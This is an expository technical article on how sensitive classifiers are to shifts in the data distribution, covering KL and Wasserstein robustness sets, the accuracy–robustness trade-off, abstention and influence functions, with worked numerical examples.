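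*Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics* (2015) uses bounds of this kind for random processes that evolve over time, where estimating each sensitivity by simulation takes a lot of computation. It stresses that a tight bound depends on finding the best constant to multiply the Fisher information.

### The worst small shift of any shape

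SD(ℓ) is also the answer to a different question, which is how much damage a small shift can do if it need not keep the classes normal. To answer it, we need a measure of the size of a shift that doesn't refer to parameters. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution Q from the original P is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(q/p)]

Here q and p are the two densities, and the average is over cases drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise, and it doesn't depend on the units of x. It measures how quickly the shift can be detected from data. If D is 0.028, the log-likelihood ratio for 100 cases from Q with known classes will average 2.8 in favour of Q over P. For a small shift h in the parameters, D is approximately hᵀIh/2, so S_F compares shifts of equal divergence.

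Raising the class-0 mean from 0 to 3 gives a divergence of 0.028, and raising the class-1 standard deviation from 4 to 5 gives 0.029. These two shifts are about equally visible, but rule 1's accuracy falls by 0.054 in the first and 0.035 in the second. The simulated attack that raised the same standard deviation to 7 has a divergence of 0.236, more than eight times as large as either.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, considers every distribution whose divergence from the original is at most η. He proves that for small η the highest expected cost is

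E[ℓ] + √(2η)·SD(ℓ) + terms of order η and smaller

The leading term follows from the same inequality as before. Any such Q reweights each case by L = q/p, which averages 1. The expected loss then changes by Cov(ℓ, L), which is at most SD(ℓ) times SD(L). For weights close to 1, the divergence is about half the variance of L, so SD(L) is about √(2η) when the divergence is η. The change is largest when the weights increase linearly with the loss. A shift in the parameters produces weights of about 1 plus a combination of the scores, which usually can't match the loss exactly, so S_F is usually smaller than SD(ℓ).

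For rule 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the worst shift that keeps both classes normal raises the class-0 mean by about 1.4, lowers the class-1 mean by 0.3, and raises the standard deviations by 0.1 and 0.3. This reduces accuracy by 0.040, compared with 0.060 for the worst shift of any shape. Lam's exact solution weights each case in proportion to an exponential function of its loss. Under 0–1 loss there are only two weights, and here the cases that rule 1 gets wrong become 28 percent more common and those it gets right about 8 percent less common.

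Lam developed the theory for problems such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, where costs vary widely and their standard deviation is informative. Under 0–1 loss, however, the standard deviation depends only on the error rate. If two rules both beat a coin toss, the more accurate one has the smaller SD(ℓ), so this measure ranks rule 1 ahead of rule 2 only because rule 1 makes fewer mistakes.

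Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the same holds for larger shifts and for a family of divergences that includes KL. Under 0–1 loss, the rule with the lower ordinary risk also has the lower worst-case risk, until the allowed shift is so large that the worst-case risk reaches 1. The worst case over all nearby distributions therefore doesn't help someone choose between rules 1 and 2 if they already know the rules' accuracies. Hu and colleagues see this as a sign that the set of permitted shifts is too wide.

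### Worst-case sensitivity

The KL divergence is one of many ways to measure the size of a shift. In *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) treat these measures together. They use an uncertainty set of size ε, which contains only the original distribution when ε is zero and grows with ε. Worst-case sensitivity is the rate at which the highest expected cost over this set rises as ε increases from zero.

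For some sets that rate is infinite at zero, because the worst-case expected loss initially grows like √ε. Gotoh and colleagues then divide the increase by √ε instead of ε. This happens with smooth divergences, which average a smooth, strictly convex function φ of the ratio q/p, with a minimum of zero at a ratio of 1. The divergence grows with the square of a small reweighting, so a set of size ε allows reweightings of order √ε. The worst-case sensitivity is √(2Var(ℓ)/φ″(1)), which for KL is √2 times the standard deviation of the loss.

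Total variation here is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. The worst shift moves probability from the outcome with the lowest loss to the one with the highest, so the sensitivity is half the range of the loss. Under 0–1 loss, the range is 1 for every rule that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so all such rules have a sensitivity of 0.5 and total variation can't distinguish between them.

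When the shift is measured by Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the data must move, the sensitivity is the steepest slope of the loss between any observed point and any other point. The formula assumes that this slope is bounded, which fails for 0–1 loss because it jumps at the decision boundary.

We can still work out the worst case for a classifier if inputs can move but their true classes can't change. Pushing the correctly classified inputs nearest to a boundary just across it causes the most errors for a given average movement. Let c be the sum of p₀f₀ + p₁f₁ over the boundaries. Pushing all the correctly classified inputs within a small distance t of a boundary across it causes ct of additional error and requires an average movement of ct²/2. If the average movement is limited to ε, the worst-case additional error is therefore about √(2cε).

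| Uncertainty set | Increase in worst-case error | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | per √ε | 0.577 | 0.589 |
| Total variation | per ε | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Wasserstein distance | per √ε | 0.303 | 0.261 |

The three rows use different scales of ε, so values can be compared only within a row. Rule 1 is less sensitive under KL, the two rules tie under total variation, and rule 2 is less sensitive under the Wasserstein distance because fewer inputs lie near rule 2's boundaries.

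*On the Distributional Robustness of Finite Rational Inattention Models* (Melo, 2022) applies the idea to a decision maker who pays for information and doubts her prior probabilities for the states of the world. Her worst-case sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of her expected payoff across the states. If only the class frequencies can change, a classifier's sensitivity has the same form, with classes as the states. The standard deviation of the error rate across the two classes is 0.113 for rule 1 and 0.185 for rule 2. These are the class frequencies' contributions to S_F, before squaring.

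### A set defines a measure of robustness

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) argues that choosing an uncertainty set means choosing which weakness to reduce. DRO picks the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. When the set is small, this amounts to minimising the ordinary expected loss plus a multiple of worst-case sensitivity, which the paper argues is a measure of robustness in its own right.

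Its inventory example shows how much this can matter. A shop buys an item for 2 and sells it for 10, gets nothing for unsold stock, and loses 4 for each unit of demand it fails to meet. Demand usually comes from a distribution with a mean of 10, but one time in ten it comes from one with a mean of 100. Minimising the average cost over 100 simulated demands gives an order of 24 units. A DRO model with a smooth divergence raises the order to 44, which shortens the long tail of high costs. Another model uses a "budgeted" set, which limits how much more likely any outcome can become. This model's sensitivity depends only on how far the lowest cost lies below the average, and the model cuts the order to 18, which lengthens the tail of high costs. Measured by the standard deviation of the cost, the order of 18 is less robust than the original order of 24.

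The paper's remedy is to look at the distribution of costs first, find the part that causes concern, and choose a set whose sensitivity depends on that part. To choose the size of the set, the paper plots expected cost against sensitivity as ε varies. In the inventory example, lowering the standard deviation from 211 to 190 reduces the expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. When the loss of expected profit is this large, the paper suggests changing the problem. If the shop can buy the right to return unsold items, it gets money back when sales are poor, which lowers the standard deviation with little or no reduction in average profit.

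The same paper extends the approach from average cost to the average of the worst outcomes. In an example with 30 industry stock indices and 1,082 months of returns, the total-variation set gave the best trade-off when total variation also measured the sensitivity, and the budgeted set gave the best one under its own measure. A comparison between robust methods can therefore depend on which method's measure of sensitivity is used.

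### Named parameters or all nearby distributions

People can act on derivatives with respect to named parameters. An operator of rule 1, for example, would know to watch for wider variation in class 1 and a rising class-0 mean. But these derivatives don't account for changes in the distribution that leave the parameters the same. Suppose class 1 becomes uniformly distributed between 2.07 and 15.93, which keeps its mean at 9 and its standard deviation at 4. The four derivatives predict no change in accuracy, but rule 1's accuracy falls from 0.789 to 0.781 and rule 2's rises from 0.777 to 0.796, making rule 2 the more accurate rule.

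A KL set includes shifts like this one, but its worst case is an implausible forecast. The worst distribution for rule 1 has densities that jump at exactly 3.65 and 18.78, the rule's boundaries. A change in the weather or the customer base wouldn't depend on where those boundaries are. An attacker might know where they are, but KL divergence is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. In the simple example, the attack moves inputs within 0.5 of the boundary just far enough to cross it. If it moves them all to a single point, its KL divergence is infinite, so no KL set of finite size contains it, even though its Wasserstein distance is only 0.04.

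Fisher scaling has a similar limitation, because it treats equally detectable shifts as equally serious, and a shift that is hard to detect isn't necessarily likely. If records show how the parameters have varied in the past, their covariance matrix Σ is a better scale than I⁻¹. The expression √(gᵀΣg) then approximates the standard deviation of accuracy from one period to the next. It is also unaffected by a change of units and, for small variations, by the choice between standard deviation and variance. If only the class-1 standard deviation has varied, typically by 1, the result is 0.033 for rule 1 and 0.020 for rule 2, which are the original values of S.

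*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) separates doubt about the parameters, θ, from doubt about the assumed shape of the distribution. It starts from the posterior, the probabilities that an analyst assigns to values of θ after seeing the data. For smooth divergences, sensitivity to errors in the posterior is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected cost across plausible values of θ. Sensitivity to errors in the assumed shape is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost for a given θ, averaged over those values. As more data make the estimate of θ more precise, sensitivity to errors in the posterior vanishes, but sensitivity to errors in the assumed shape generally remains.

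For a fixed classifier and a large sample of n labelled cases, the first standard deviation is approximately S_F/√n and the second is approximately SD(ℓ). For rule 1, they are about 0.028 and 0.408 with 100 cases. With 10,000 cases, the first falls to about 0.003 and the second doesn't change. This applies when θ is unknown but constant. No amount of past data can rule out a later change in θ.

Hu and colleagues propose imposing some structure on how the distribution may shift, as a compromise between varying a few parameters and allowing every nearby distribution. A simple case is to let only the class frequencies change. The worst case then no longer depends only on overall accuracy. If class 0 grows from 50 to 70 percent of cases, rule 1's accuracy falls to 0.744 and rule 2's to 0.703, so their gap grows from 0.0125 to 0.041. If class 1 grows to 70 percent instead, rule 2 becomes more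 accurate than rule 1, at 0.851 against 0.834. Choosing the structure requires knowledge of the application, such as whether the class frequencies are likely to change while the distribution within each class stays the same.

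## Is the most accurate rule always more sensitive than its neighbours?

The most accurate rule is not always more sensitive than its neighbours. Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that a classifier must become more sensitive to reach its highest accuracy, but they prove only that, under two assumptions, some small move of the boundaries away from their most accurate positions lowers S. The assumptions fail in the simple example with means 0 and 2, where the most accurate boundary is at 1 and every other boundary nearby is more sensitive.

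### The theorem and its proof

Let y* be the boundaries of the most accurate rule. Al Makdah and colleagues assume that:

- at y*, one parameter θⱼ has a larger derivative, in absolute value, than every other parameter;
- at least one of the best boundaries moves when θⱼ changes, and accuracy has a non-zero second derivative at that boundary.

They conclude that the slope of S with respect to the boundaries is not zero at y*.

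The proof starts from the slope of accuracy with respect to the boundaries, g = ∂A/∂y, which is zero at the best boundaries for every value of θ. It therefore stays at zero if θⱼ changes and the boundaries follow:

∂g/∂θⱼ + (∂²A/∂y²)(∂y*/∂θⱼ) = 0

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so ∂g/∂θⱼ is also the rate at which ∂A/∂θⱼ changes when the boundaries move. This gives

∂/∂y (∂A/∂θⱼ) = −(∂²A/∂y²)(∂y*/∂θⱼ)

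Because θⱼ alone has the largest derivative, S equals |∂A/∂θⱼ| near y*, so the left side is the slope of S up to sign. Each boundary adds a separate term to accuracy, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. Together with the second assumption, this means that at least one component of the right side is non-zero. Moving a boundary therefore changes a parameter's influence to first order if the best place for that boundary depends on the parameter.

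A non-zero slope means S falls in one direction and rises in the opposite one. So even where the theorem applies, the most accurate rule has some neighbours that are less accurate and more sensitive. The table shows this for rule 1, which chooses class 1 between 3.65 and 18.78 when the classes have means 0 and 9 and standard deviations 9 and 4. The figures come from the normal formulas.

| Move of both boundaries | Accuracy | S |
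|---|---|---|
| 0.5 inward | 0.7880 | 0.0368 |
| None (rule 1) | 0.7891 | 0.0334 |
| 0.5 outward | 0.7880 | 0.0297 |
| 1.0 outward | 0.7850 | 0.0260 |
| 1.82 outward (rule 2) | 0.7766 | 0.0201 |

### Why the first step is cheap

Accuracy is flat at its peak, so a small move of the boundaries lowers accuracy in proportion to the square of the move, while S falls in proportion to the move itself. Moving each boundary of rule 1 outward by 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.0011 and S by 11 percent. Moving them all the way to rule 2 lowers accuracy by 0.0125, more than ten times as much, and S by 40 percent, less than four times as much. A small move is therefore a good first step for someone who wants a less sensitive rule.

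Whether moving the boundaries even slightly is worthwhile depends on how one expects the distribution to change. If the standard deviation of class 1 rises from 4 to 5, the rule with boundaries 0.5 further out has an accuracy of 0.756, against 0.754 for rule 1. If it falls to 3, rule 1 has the higher accuracy, 0.819 against 0.814. When both changes are equally likely, rule 1 has the higher average, 0.787 against 0.785. A lower S reduces the gains from favourable changes as well as the losses from unfavourable ones, so it makes most sense against an attacker, who will choose the unfavourable direction.

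Al Makdah and colleagues also point out that the best rule with a single boundary, at 3.65, is less accurate (0.783) and less sensitive (S = 0.0273) than rule 1. They offer this as an explanation of why linear classifiers sometimes withstand attacks better than neural networks. But rule 1 with its boundaries moved outward by 1.0 is more accurate and less sensitive than the single-boundary rule, so the lower sensitivity comes from where the boundaries are, not from having fewer of them.

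They then searched numerically for the least sensitive rule at each level of accuracy, using up to nine boundaries. Above an accuracy of 0.72, four boundaries did as well as nine. They conjecture that the data limit how low sensitivity can go at a given accuracy, however many boundaries a rule has. However, their search was unreliable at lower accuracies and covered only one pair of normal classes.

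### When the largest derivatives tie

For normal classes, the assumption that one parameter has the largest derivative fails more often than it might seem. Raising both class means together is equivalent to lowering all the boundaries, which has no first-order effect at the most accurate rule, so

∂A/∂μ₀ + ∂A/∂μ₁ = 0

The two mean derivatives are therefore always equal and opposite at the optimum. For rule 1, they are −0.0179 and 0.0179. If one mean is the most influential parameter, the other ties with it, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem can apply to normal classes only when a standard deviation has the largest derivative.

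Multiplying the means, standard deviations and boundaries by the same positive factor leaves accuracy unchanged. For the most accurate rule, this implies that the distance between the means times ∂A/∂μ₁ equals −(σ₀∂A/∂σ₀ + σ₁∂A/∂σ₁). A mean can therefore have the largest derivative only if the distance between the means is no greater than the sum of the standard deviations.

Al Makdah and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, with means 0 and 5 and standard deviations 4 and 3. The derivatives have size 0.043 for both means, 0.024 for the class-0 standard deviation and 0.040 for the class-1 standard deviation. Their graph shows no trade-off at the point of highest accuracy. They present the tie between the means as a violation of an otherwise reasonable assumption, and do not mention that the means always tie.

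The trade-off disappears because the rule behaves as if it had only one boundary, between the means. The best boundaries are at 2.19 and 20.66, but hardly any inputs come near 20.66. At 2.19 the weighted densities of the two classes are equal, and these densities are the sizes of the mean derivatives. Moving that boundary towards either mean raises the density of that class there, and S rises with it.

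In the simple example too, moving the boundary from 1 to 1.1 or 0.9 raises S from 0.121 to 0.133. A single-boundary rule is less sensitive than the most accurate one only if its boundary is above 3 or below −1, where accuracy is under 0.58. Adding boundaries can lower S slightly, but with a large loss of accuracy. For example, if the rule assigns inputs between 2.4 and 2.6 to class 0, S falls to 0.117 and accuracy falls by 0.033.

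This result also depends on how we describe and measure the shift. Suppose the two classes always have the same standard deviation. The derivative with respect to it is then the largest, at 0.242, with no tie. But the best boundary is halfway between the means whatever the standard deviation is, so the theorem's second assumption fails instead.

| Measure | Boundary at 1 | Boundary at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
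| Accuracy | 0.8413 | 0.8401 |
| S, separate standard deviations | 0.1210 | 0.1330 |
| S, one shared standard deviation | 0.2420 | 0.2396 |
| Euclidean length, separate standard deviations | 0.2420 | 0.2414 |

With a shared standard deviation, the most accurate boundary is more sensitive than its neighbours, even when sensitivity is measured by the Euclidean length of the derivatives. But under both measures sensitivity is flat at that boundary, as accuracy is, so a small shift away from it gives no first-order reduction in sensitivity. Al Makdah and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the Euclidean length may not need the uniqueness assumption, but in the published letter they note that the trade-off they observe with this measure may not hold in general. In the simple example, the slope of the Euclidean length is zero by symmetry.

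A tie does not always rule out a trade-off either. In the example with means 0 and 9, if we describe the spreads by their variances, the two means tie as rule 1's most influential parameters, at 0.0179. The derivative for each mean is the difference between that class's densities at the two boundaries. Moving the upper boundary inward, where both densities are higher, shrinks both differences. Moving it from 18.78 to 17.78 lowers S to 0.0173 and reduces accuracy by 0.0006. If we use standard deviations instead, the same move raises S from 0.0334 to 0.0371, so it now counts as making the rule less robust, although the rule and the data are the same.

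The choice of parameters can have the same effect where the theorem does apply. For the earlier exponential classes with rates 1 and 2, the best boundary is 0.693. If only the higher rate can change, raising the boundary to 0.8 lowers S from 0.087 to 0.081 and reduces accuracy by 0.0013. If both rates can change, the lower rate has more influence, and the boundary has to move down to lower S. Moving it to 0.6 lowers S from 0.173 to 0.165.

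### Class frequencies

In the simple example, there is a real trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity when the class frequencies change. A fixed rule's risk is linear in p₁, with a slope equal to the miss rate (the share of class-1 inputs assigned to class 0) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of class-0 inputs assigned to class 1). Al Makdah and colleagues leave the frequencies out of θ, but their proof also works if θ is p₁.

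Suppose class 1 makes up 20 percent of cases. The best boundary is 1 + ½ ln(p₀/p₁), or 1.693. This rule misclassifies 4.5 percent of class 0 and 37.9 percent of class 1. Its risk is 0.112, which grows by 0.0033 for every percentage point that class 1 gains.

| Boundary | Risk at 20% class 1 | Slope | Risk at 50% | Risk at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.693 | 0.112 | 0.334 | 0.212 | 0.313 |
| 1.5 | 0.115 | 0.242 | 0.188 | 0.260 |
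| 1.25 | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 |

Here, too, the first reduction in sensitivity adds little to the risk. Moving the boundary from 1.693 to 1.5 raises the risk by 0.003 and lowers the sensitivity by 28 percent. Removing the rest of the sensitivity adds another 0.044 to the risk.

The boundary at 1 is the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case risk over all class frequencies. The worst-case risk of any rule is the larger of its two error rates, because one class could make up all the cases. The two rates are equal at 1, and moving the boundary either way increases one of them. If the classes are equally frequent to begin with, this boundary is also the most accurate one, so there is no trade-off.

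However, the minimax rule protects against frequencies that may never occur. Its risk is lower than that of the boundary at 1.693 only when class 1 exceeds 34 percent of cases. If we are confident that the share will stay between 10 and 30 percent, the boundary with the lowest worst-case risk is 1.424, which is also the most accurate boundary when the share is 30 percent. Its risk in that range is at most 0.139, compared with maximums of 0.145 for the boundary at 1.693 and 0.159 for the minimax rule.

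*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows how to check on a graph whether such uncertainty matters. The graph plots each classifier's detection rate against its false-alarm rate. Each combination of class frequencies and costs sets the slope of a line, and the best classifier is the one on the highest line with that slope. In the paper's example, negative cases are five times as common as positive ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a missed positive costs $200 to $250. These ranges give slopes between 1/5 and 1/2, and the same classifier is best throughout. For slopes between 1/2 and 3, three classifiers are each best for part of the range, so the user needs better information before choosing.

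### Better rules and easier problems

So far we have compared rules for the same classes. Comparisons between problems can show the opposite pattern, as they do for normal classes with a fixed common standard deviation when only the means can change. In their preprint, Al Makdah and colleagues also prove this for exponential classes when only one rate can change. If the rates are in the ratio r and the lower one is 1, the best accuracy is

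A = ½ + ½(r − 1)r^(−r/(r−1))

As the ratio rises from 2 to 4 to 10, the accuracy rises from 0.625 to 0.736 to 0.848, and S falls from 0.087 to 0.036 to 0.010. The published letter leaves out both proofs, so it doesn't correct the misprinted exponent in the normal formula.

Like the theorem, this pattern depends on which parameters can change. If the shared standard deviation of two normal classes can change, S rises from 0.200 to 0.242 as the distance between the means grows from 1.2 to 2 standard deviations, even though accuracy rises from 0.726 to 0.841. When the classes overlap heavily, accuracy is already low, so a wider spread lowers it less.

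Researchers therefore need to hold the problem fixed when they look for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in experiments. If they compare classifiers on different datasets, easy datasets may make the two appear to go together. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 neural networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and finds that smaller changes to the input were generally enough to make the more accurate networks misclassify it. The networks share the same data but differ in design, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself caused the weakness.

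### A stricter trade-off in estimation

*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a similar result for linear filters, which estimate the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. Sensitivity here is the rate at which the mean squared error grows with the measurement noise. Allowing more error under normal conditions always reduces the lowest attainable sensitivity, until the filter ignores its measurements. The Kalman filter, the most accurate linear filter when the noise levels are known, is the most sensitive of the filters that attain these minimums.

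In the simplest case, the most accurate rule is always more sensitive than some of its neighbours. Suppose a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and we estimate it by multiplying a noisy measurement by K. If the noise has variance R, the mean squared error is (1 − K)² + K²R, and the sensitivity of that error to R is K². When R is 1, the best K is 0.5, with an error of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.25. Lowering K to 0.4 raises the error to 0.52 and cuts the sensitivity to 0.16. If R then rises to 4, the error is 1.00 with K at 0.4 and 1.25 with K at 0.5. Lowering K towards 0 always reduces the effect of the noise, and because only R can change, there is no second parameter whose sensitivity could tie with R's.

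In a simulation of a vehicle that locates itself with a camera, a controller using the Kalman filter followed the intended path more closely than one using a less sensitive filter when the noise was near its expected level. The controller with the less sensitive filter did better when the noise was much higher. Similarly, the less sensitive of rules 1 and 2 does better only when the shift is large enough.

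### Declining to answer

A classifier can also become more robust by abstaining on doubtful inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, keep the boundaries fixed and add a region where the classifier gives no answer. They also replace the derivative with the error under a chosen altered distribution, so their measure can describe a large shift if that shift is known.

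They define nominal error as the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Adversarial error is the share of inputs from the altered distribution that it gets wrong, and abstentions don't count as errors here. They prove that enlarging the abstention region always raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error. The proof only requires adding up the probability in the added part of the region. Inputs there that the classifier used to get right now count as nominal errors, and altered inputs there that it used to get wrong no longer count as adversarial errors.

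In their example, the classes are exponential with rates 1.5 and 0.5, which an attacker changes to 1.2 and 0.7. Without abstention, the most accurate boundary gives a nominal error of 0.308 and an adversarial error of 0.402. If the classifier abstains on inputs between 0.8 and 1.4, the nominal error rises to 0.402 and the adversarial error falls to 0.308.

The theorem follows mostly from the definitions, so it needs no assumption about ties or moving boundaries. When the classifier abstains more, it makes fewer decisions on ordinary inputs but, as Al Makdah and colleagues acknowledge, no more wrong ones. Whether this is a real drawback depends on what happens after an abstention. Handing a doubtful case to a doctor may do little harm, but giving no answer in a car at speed may be very dangerous.

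They also derive a condition for the best abstention region around a set of boundaries. The reduction in adversarial error per unit of added nominal error must be the same at every edge of the region, since otherwise one could do better by extending the region at one edge and shrinking it at another. Using this condition requires knowing the altered densities.

They tested the trade-off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with four classifiers that differed in how fast their outputs could change with the input. Each classifier abstained when its highest class probability was below a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1, nominal error rose and adversarial error fell for all four, until they abstained on everything. Without abstention, the classifier whose outputs could change fastest had the lowest nominal error and the highest adversarial error. This result is more informative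 than the first because it doesn't depend on how they count abstentions.

### Is the trade-off in the data or in the training?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust to an attacker who changes each input slightly. The class is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class with probability p, say 0.95. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is small. Averaging enough weak features identifies the class almost perfectly, but an attacker who can move every feature by 2η can make the weak features look like those of the other class.

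Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under this attack. After the attack, a +1 input with a correct strong feature looks like an ordinary −1 input with a wrong one. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up a share 1 − p of ordinary cases, so an accurate classifier must label nearly all of those −1 inputs correctly, and it therefore mislabels most of the attacked +1 inputs that look like them. If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19 percent under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent in both conditions. More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

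This attack only changes the distribution's parameters, replacing η with −η, but the derivative of accuracy greatly underestimates its effect. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the rule that averages the weak features is right 99.9 percent of the time. The derivative of its accuracy with respect to η is 0.44, which predicts a loss of under 3 percentage points when η falls by 0.06, to −0.03, but accuracy actually falls to 0.1 percent.

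Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push it across. In their extreme example, the two classes alternate in stripes as wide as the attacker's reach. The most accurate rule makes no ordinary errors but is always wrong under attack, while a rule that gives every input the same class is wrong half the time with or without an attack. They use the split to design a training method, TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different outputs to nearby inputs. TRADES reached about 57 percent accuracy under attack in a setting where earlier defences reached no more than about 47 percent.

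Whether accuracy conflicts with this kind of robustness also depends on the distribution's parameters, including the class frequencies. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) studies this dependence. In the simple example with equally frequent classes, the boundary at 1 is best with or without an attacker who moves inputs by up to 0.5. If class 1 makes up 20 percent of cases, the best boundary is 1.693 without the attacker and 2.386 with the attacker. Moving the boundary from 1.693 to 2.386 reduces the error under attack from 0.208 to 0.186 but raises the ordinary error from 0.112 to 0.137.

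But protecting against a change in class frequency required moving the boundary down, towards 1, so making the rule more robust to one kind of change has made it less robust to another. If class 1 grows to half of all cases, the boundary at 2.386 has an error of 0.329, compared with 0.212 for the boundary at 1.693.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image data do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. For each image in four datasets, they measured the distance to the nearest image of another class, where distance is the largest difference in any pixel value. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, the distances were well over twice the size of the usual attacks. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, and the usual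 attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031.

They prove that if all inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can move inputs by up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Moving an input by r can't bring it closer to another class than to its own. At worst, the input ends up equally close to both, which can't happen if it moves by less than r.

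This is consistent with the proofs by Al Makdah and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues, which use normal distributions that overlap. If there is a gap between two classes and the boundary is inside it, small shifts in their means or spreads cause no errors, so the derivatives of accuracy with respect to those parameters are zero. The disagreement is about whether real data has such a gap. Yang and colleagues accept that a gap between the images in a finite dataset doesn't prove that there is one in the population, and they warn that carefully selected benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

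They blame the loss of accuracy on training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 percent accuracy on clean test images and 0 percent under attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, gave 83.5 percent on clean test images and 43.5 percent under attack, although it reached 99.8 percent on clean training images. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised the accuracy of one robust method from 92.4 to 95.2 percent on clean images and from 51.4 to 55.2 percent under attack. On CIFAR-10, the same method with dropout gained 1.6 points on clean images but lost 1.5 under attack. Poor generalisation may therefore explain part of the loss of accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it explains all of it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024)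 also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove a limit on how far protecting against attacks moves a classifier's boundary when the boundary can have any shape. For attacks of size ε, it moves by at most a multiple of ε or of √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. In the simple example with 20 percent class 1, the boundary moves by about 0.69ε when ε is small. Because accuracy is flat at its peak, this reduces ordinary accuracy by only about 0.04ε². A small reduction in S loses little accuracy for the same reason.

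*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, apart from a special case, adversarial training against attacks of a fixed size in its setting loses a constant amount of ordinary accuracy, however much data is available. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies a further conflict when data is limited, which concerns how fast a classifier can learn. For a range of attack sizes, no learning method can approach both the best ordinary accuracy and the best accuracy under attack at the fastest possible rates for every distribution in a broad class.

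## How does this sensitivity differ from the influence function?

So far the boundaries have come from a known distribution. In practice a learner has to estimate them from examples, and the influence function measures how strongly the estimate responds to a few bad examples. A simple formula connects the influence function with parameter sensitivity, but an estimate may need to respond to changes in the distribution that a classifier's accuracy should not respond to.

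### Estimates as functions of a distribution

To define the derivative, statisticians treat an estimate as a function T(P) of a whole distribution P. The mean of P is one such function, and the sample average is its value for the distribution that puts equal probability on each observation. The median, the variance and the boundary that a learner computes are also functions of P. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studies what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator with respect to P.

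Suppose we take a small share ε of the probability away from P and put it all at one point x. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes:

IF(x; T, P) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)]/ε as ε → 0

Here δₓ is the distribution that always gives x. The course notes *Robust Statistical Methods* (Nagy, 2025) interpret the influence function as the effect of adding one observation at x to a very large sample. If 99 observations average 0 and the hundredth is 10, the average rises by 0.1, which is the new observation's share of the sample, 0.01, times its influence, 10.

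The mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the influence function of the mean is x − μ. For the median m, suppose x lies above m. The new median t must satisfy (1 − ε)F(t) = ½, where F(t) is the probability of a value below t under P. F must therefore rise by about ε/2, and since it rises at the rate f(m), the median moves up by about ε/(2f(m)). A point below m moves the median down by the same amount, and in both cases the amount doesn't depend on how far x is from m.

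The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. It is infinite for the mean. For the median of a normal distribution it is 1.253σ, so moving 5 percent of the data should shift the median by at most about 0.063σ (the exact figure is 0.066σ).

Two estimates with unbounded influence functions can still differ greatly. Nagy recalls an early 20th-century dispute over how to estimate the standard deviation σ. Ronald Fisher preferred the square root of the average squared deviation, whose influence function grows with the square of the distance from the mean. Arthur Eddington preferred a multiple of the average absolute deviation, whose influence function grows only in proportion to the distance. On exactly normal data, Fisher's estimate needs 12 percent fewer observations for the same precision. But that advantage disappears if 2 observations in 1,000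 come from a normal distribution with three times the spread, and if about 5 percent do, Eddington's estimate is twice as efficient.

### The link to the distribution's parameters

Suppose P belongs to a family of distributions with a parameter θ. If θ rises by a small amount dθ, the density at x changes by f(x)s(x)dθ, where s is the score. The estimate responds to the change at each point in proportion to the influence of that point. Adding up the responses gives

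dT/dθ = ∫ IF(x)s(x)f(x) dx = E[IF·s]

This holds if T is smooth enough to respond approximately linearly to any small change in the distribution. The influence function describes how T responds when probability is added at a single point, and the score describes how changing θ redistributes probability across all the points.

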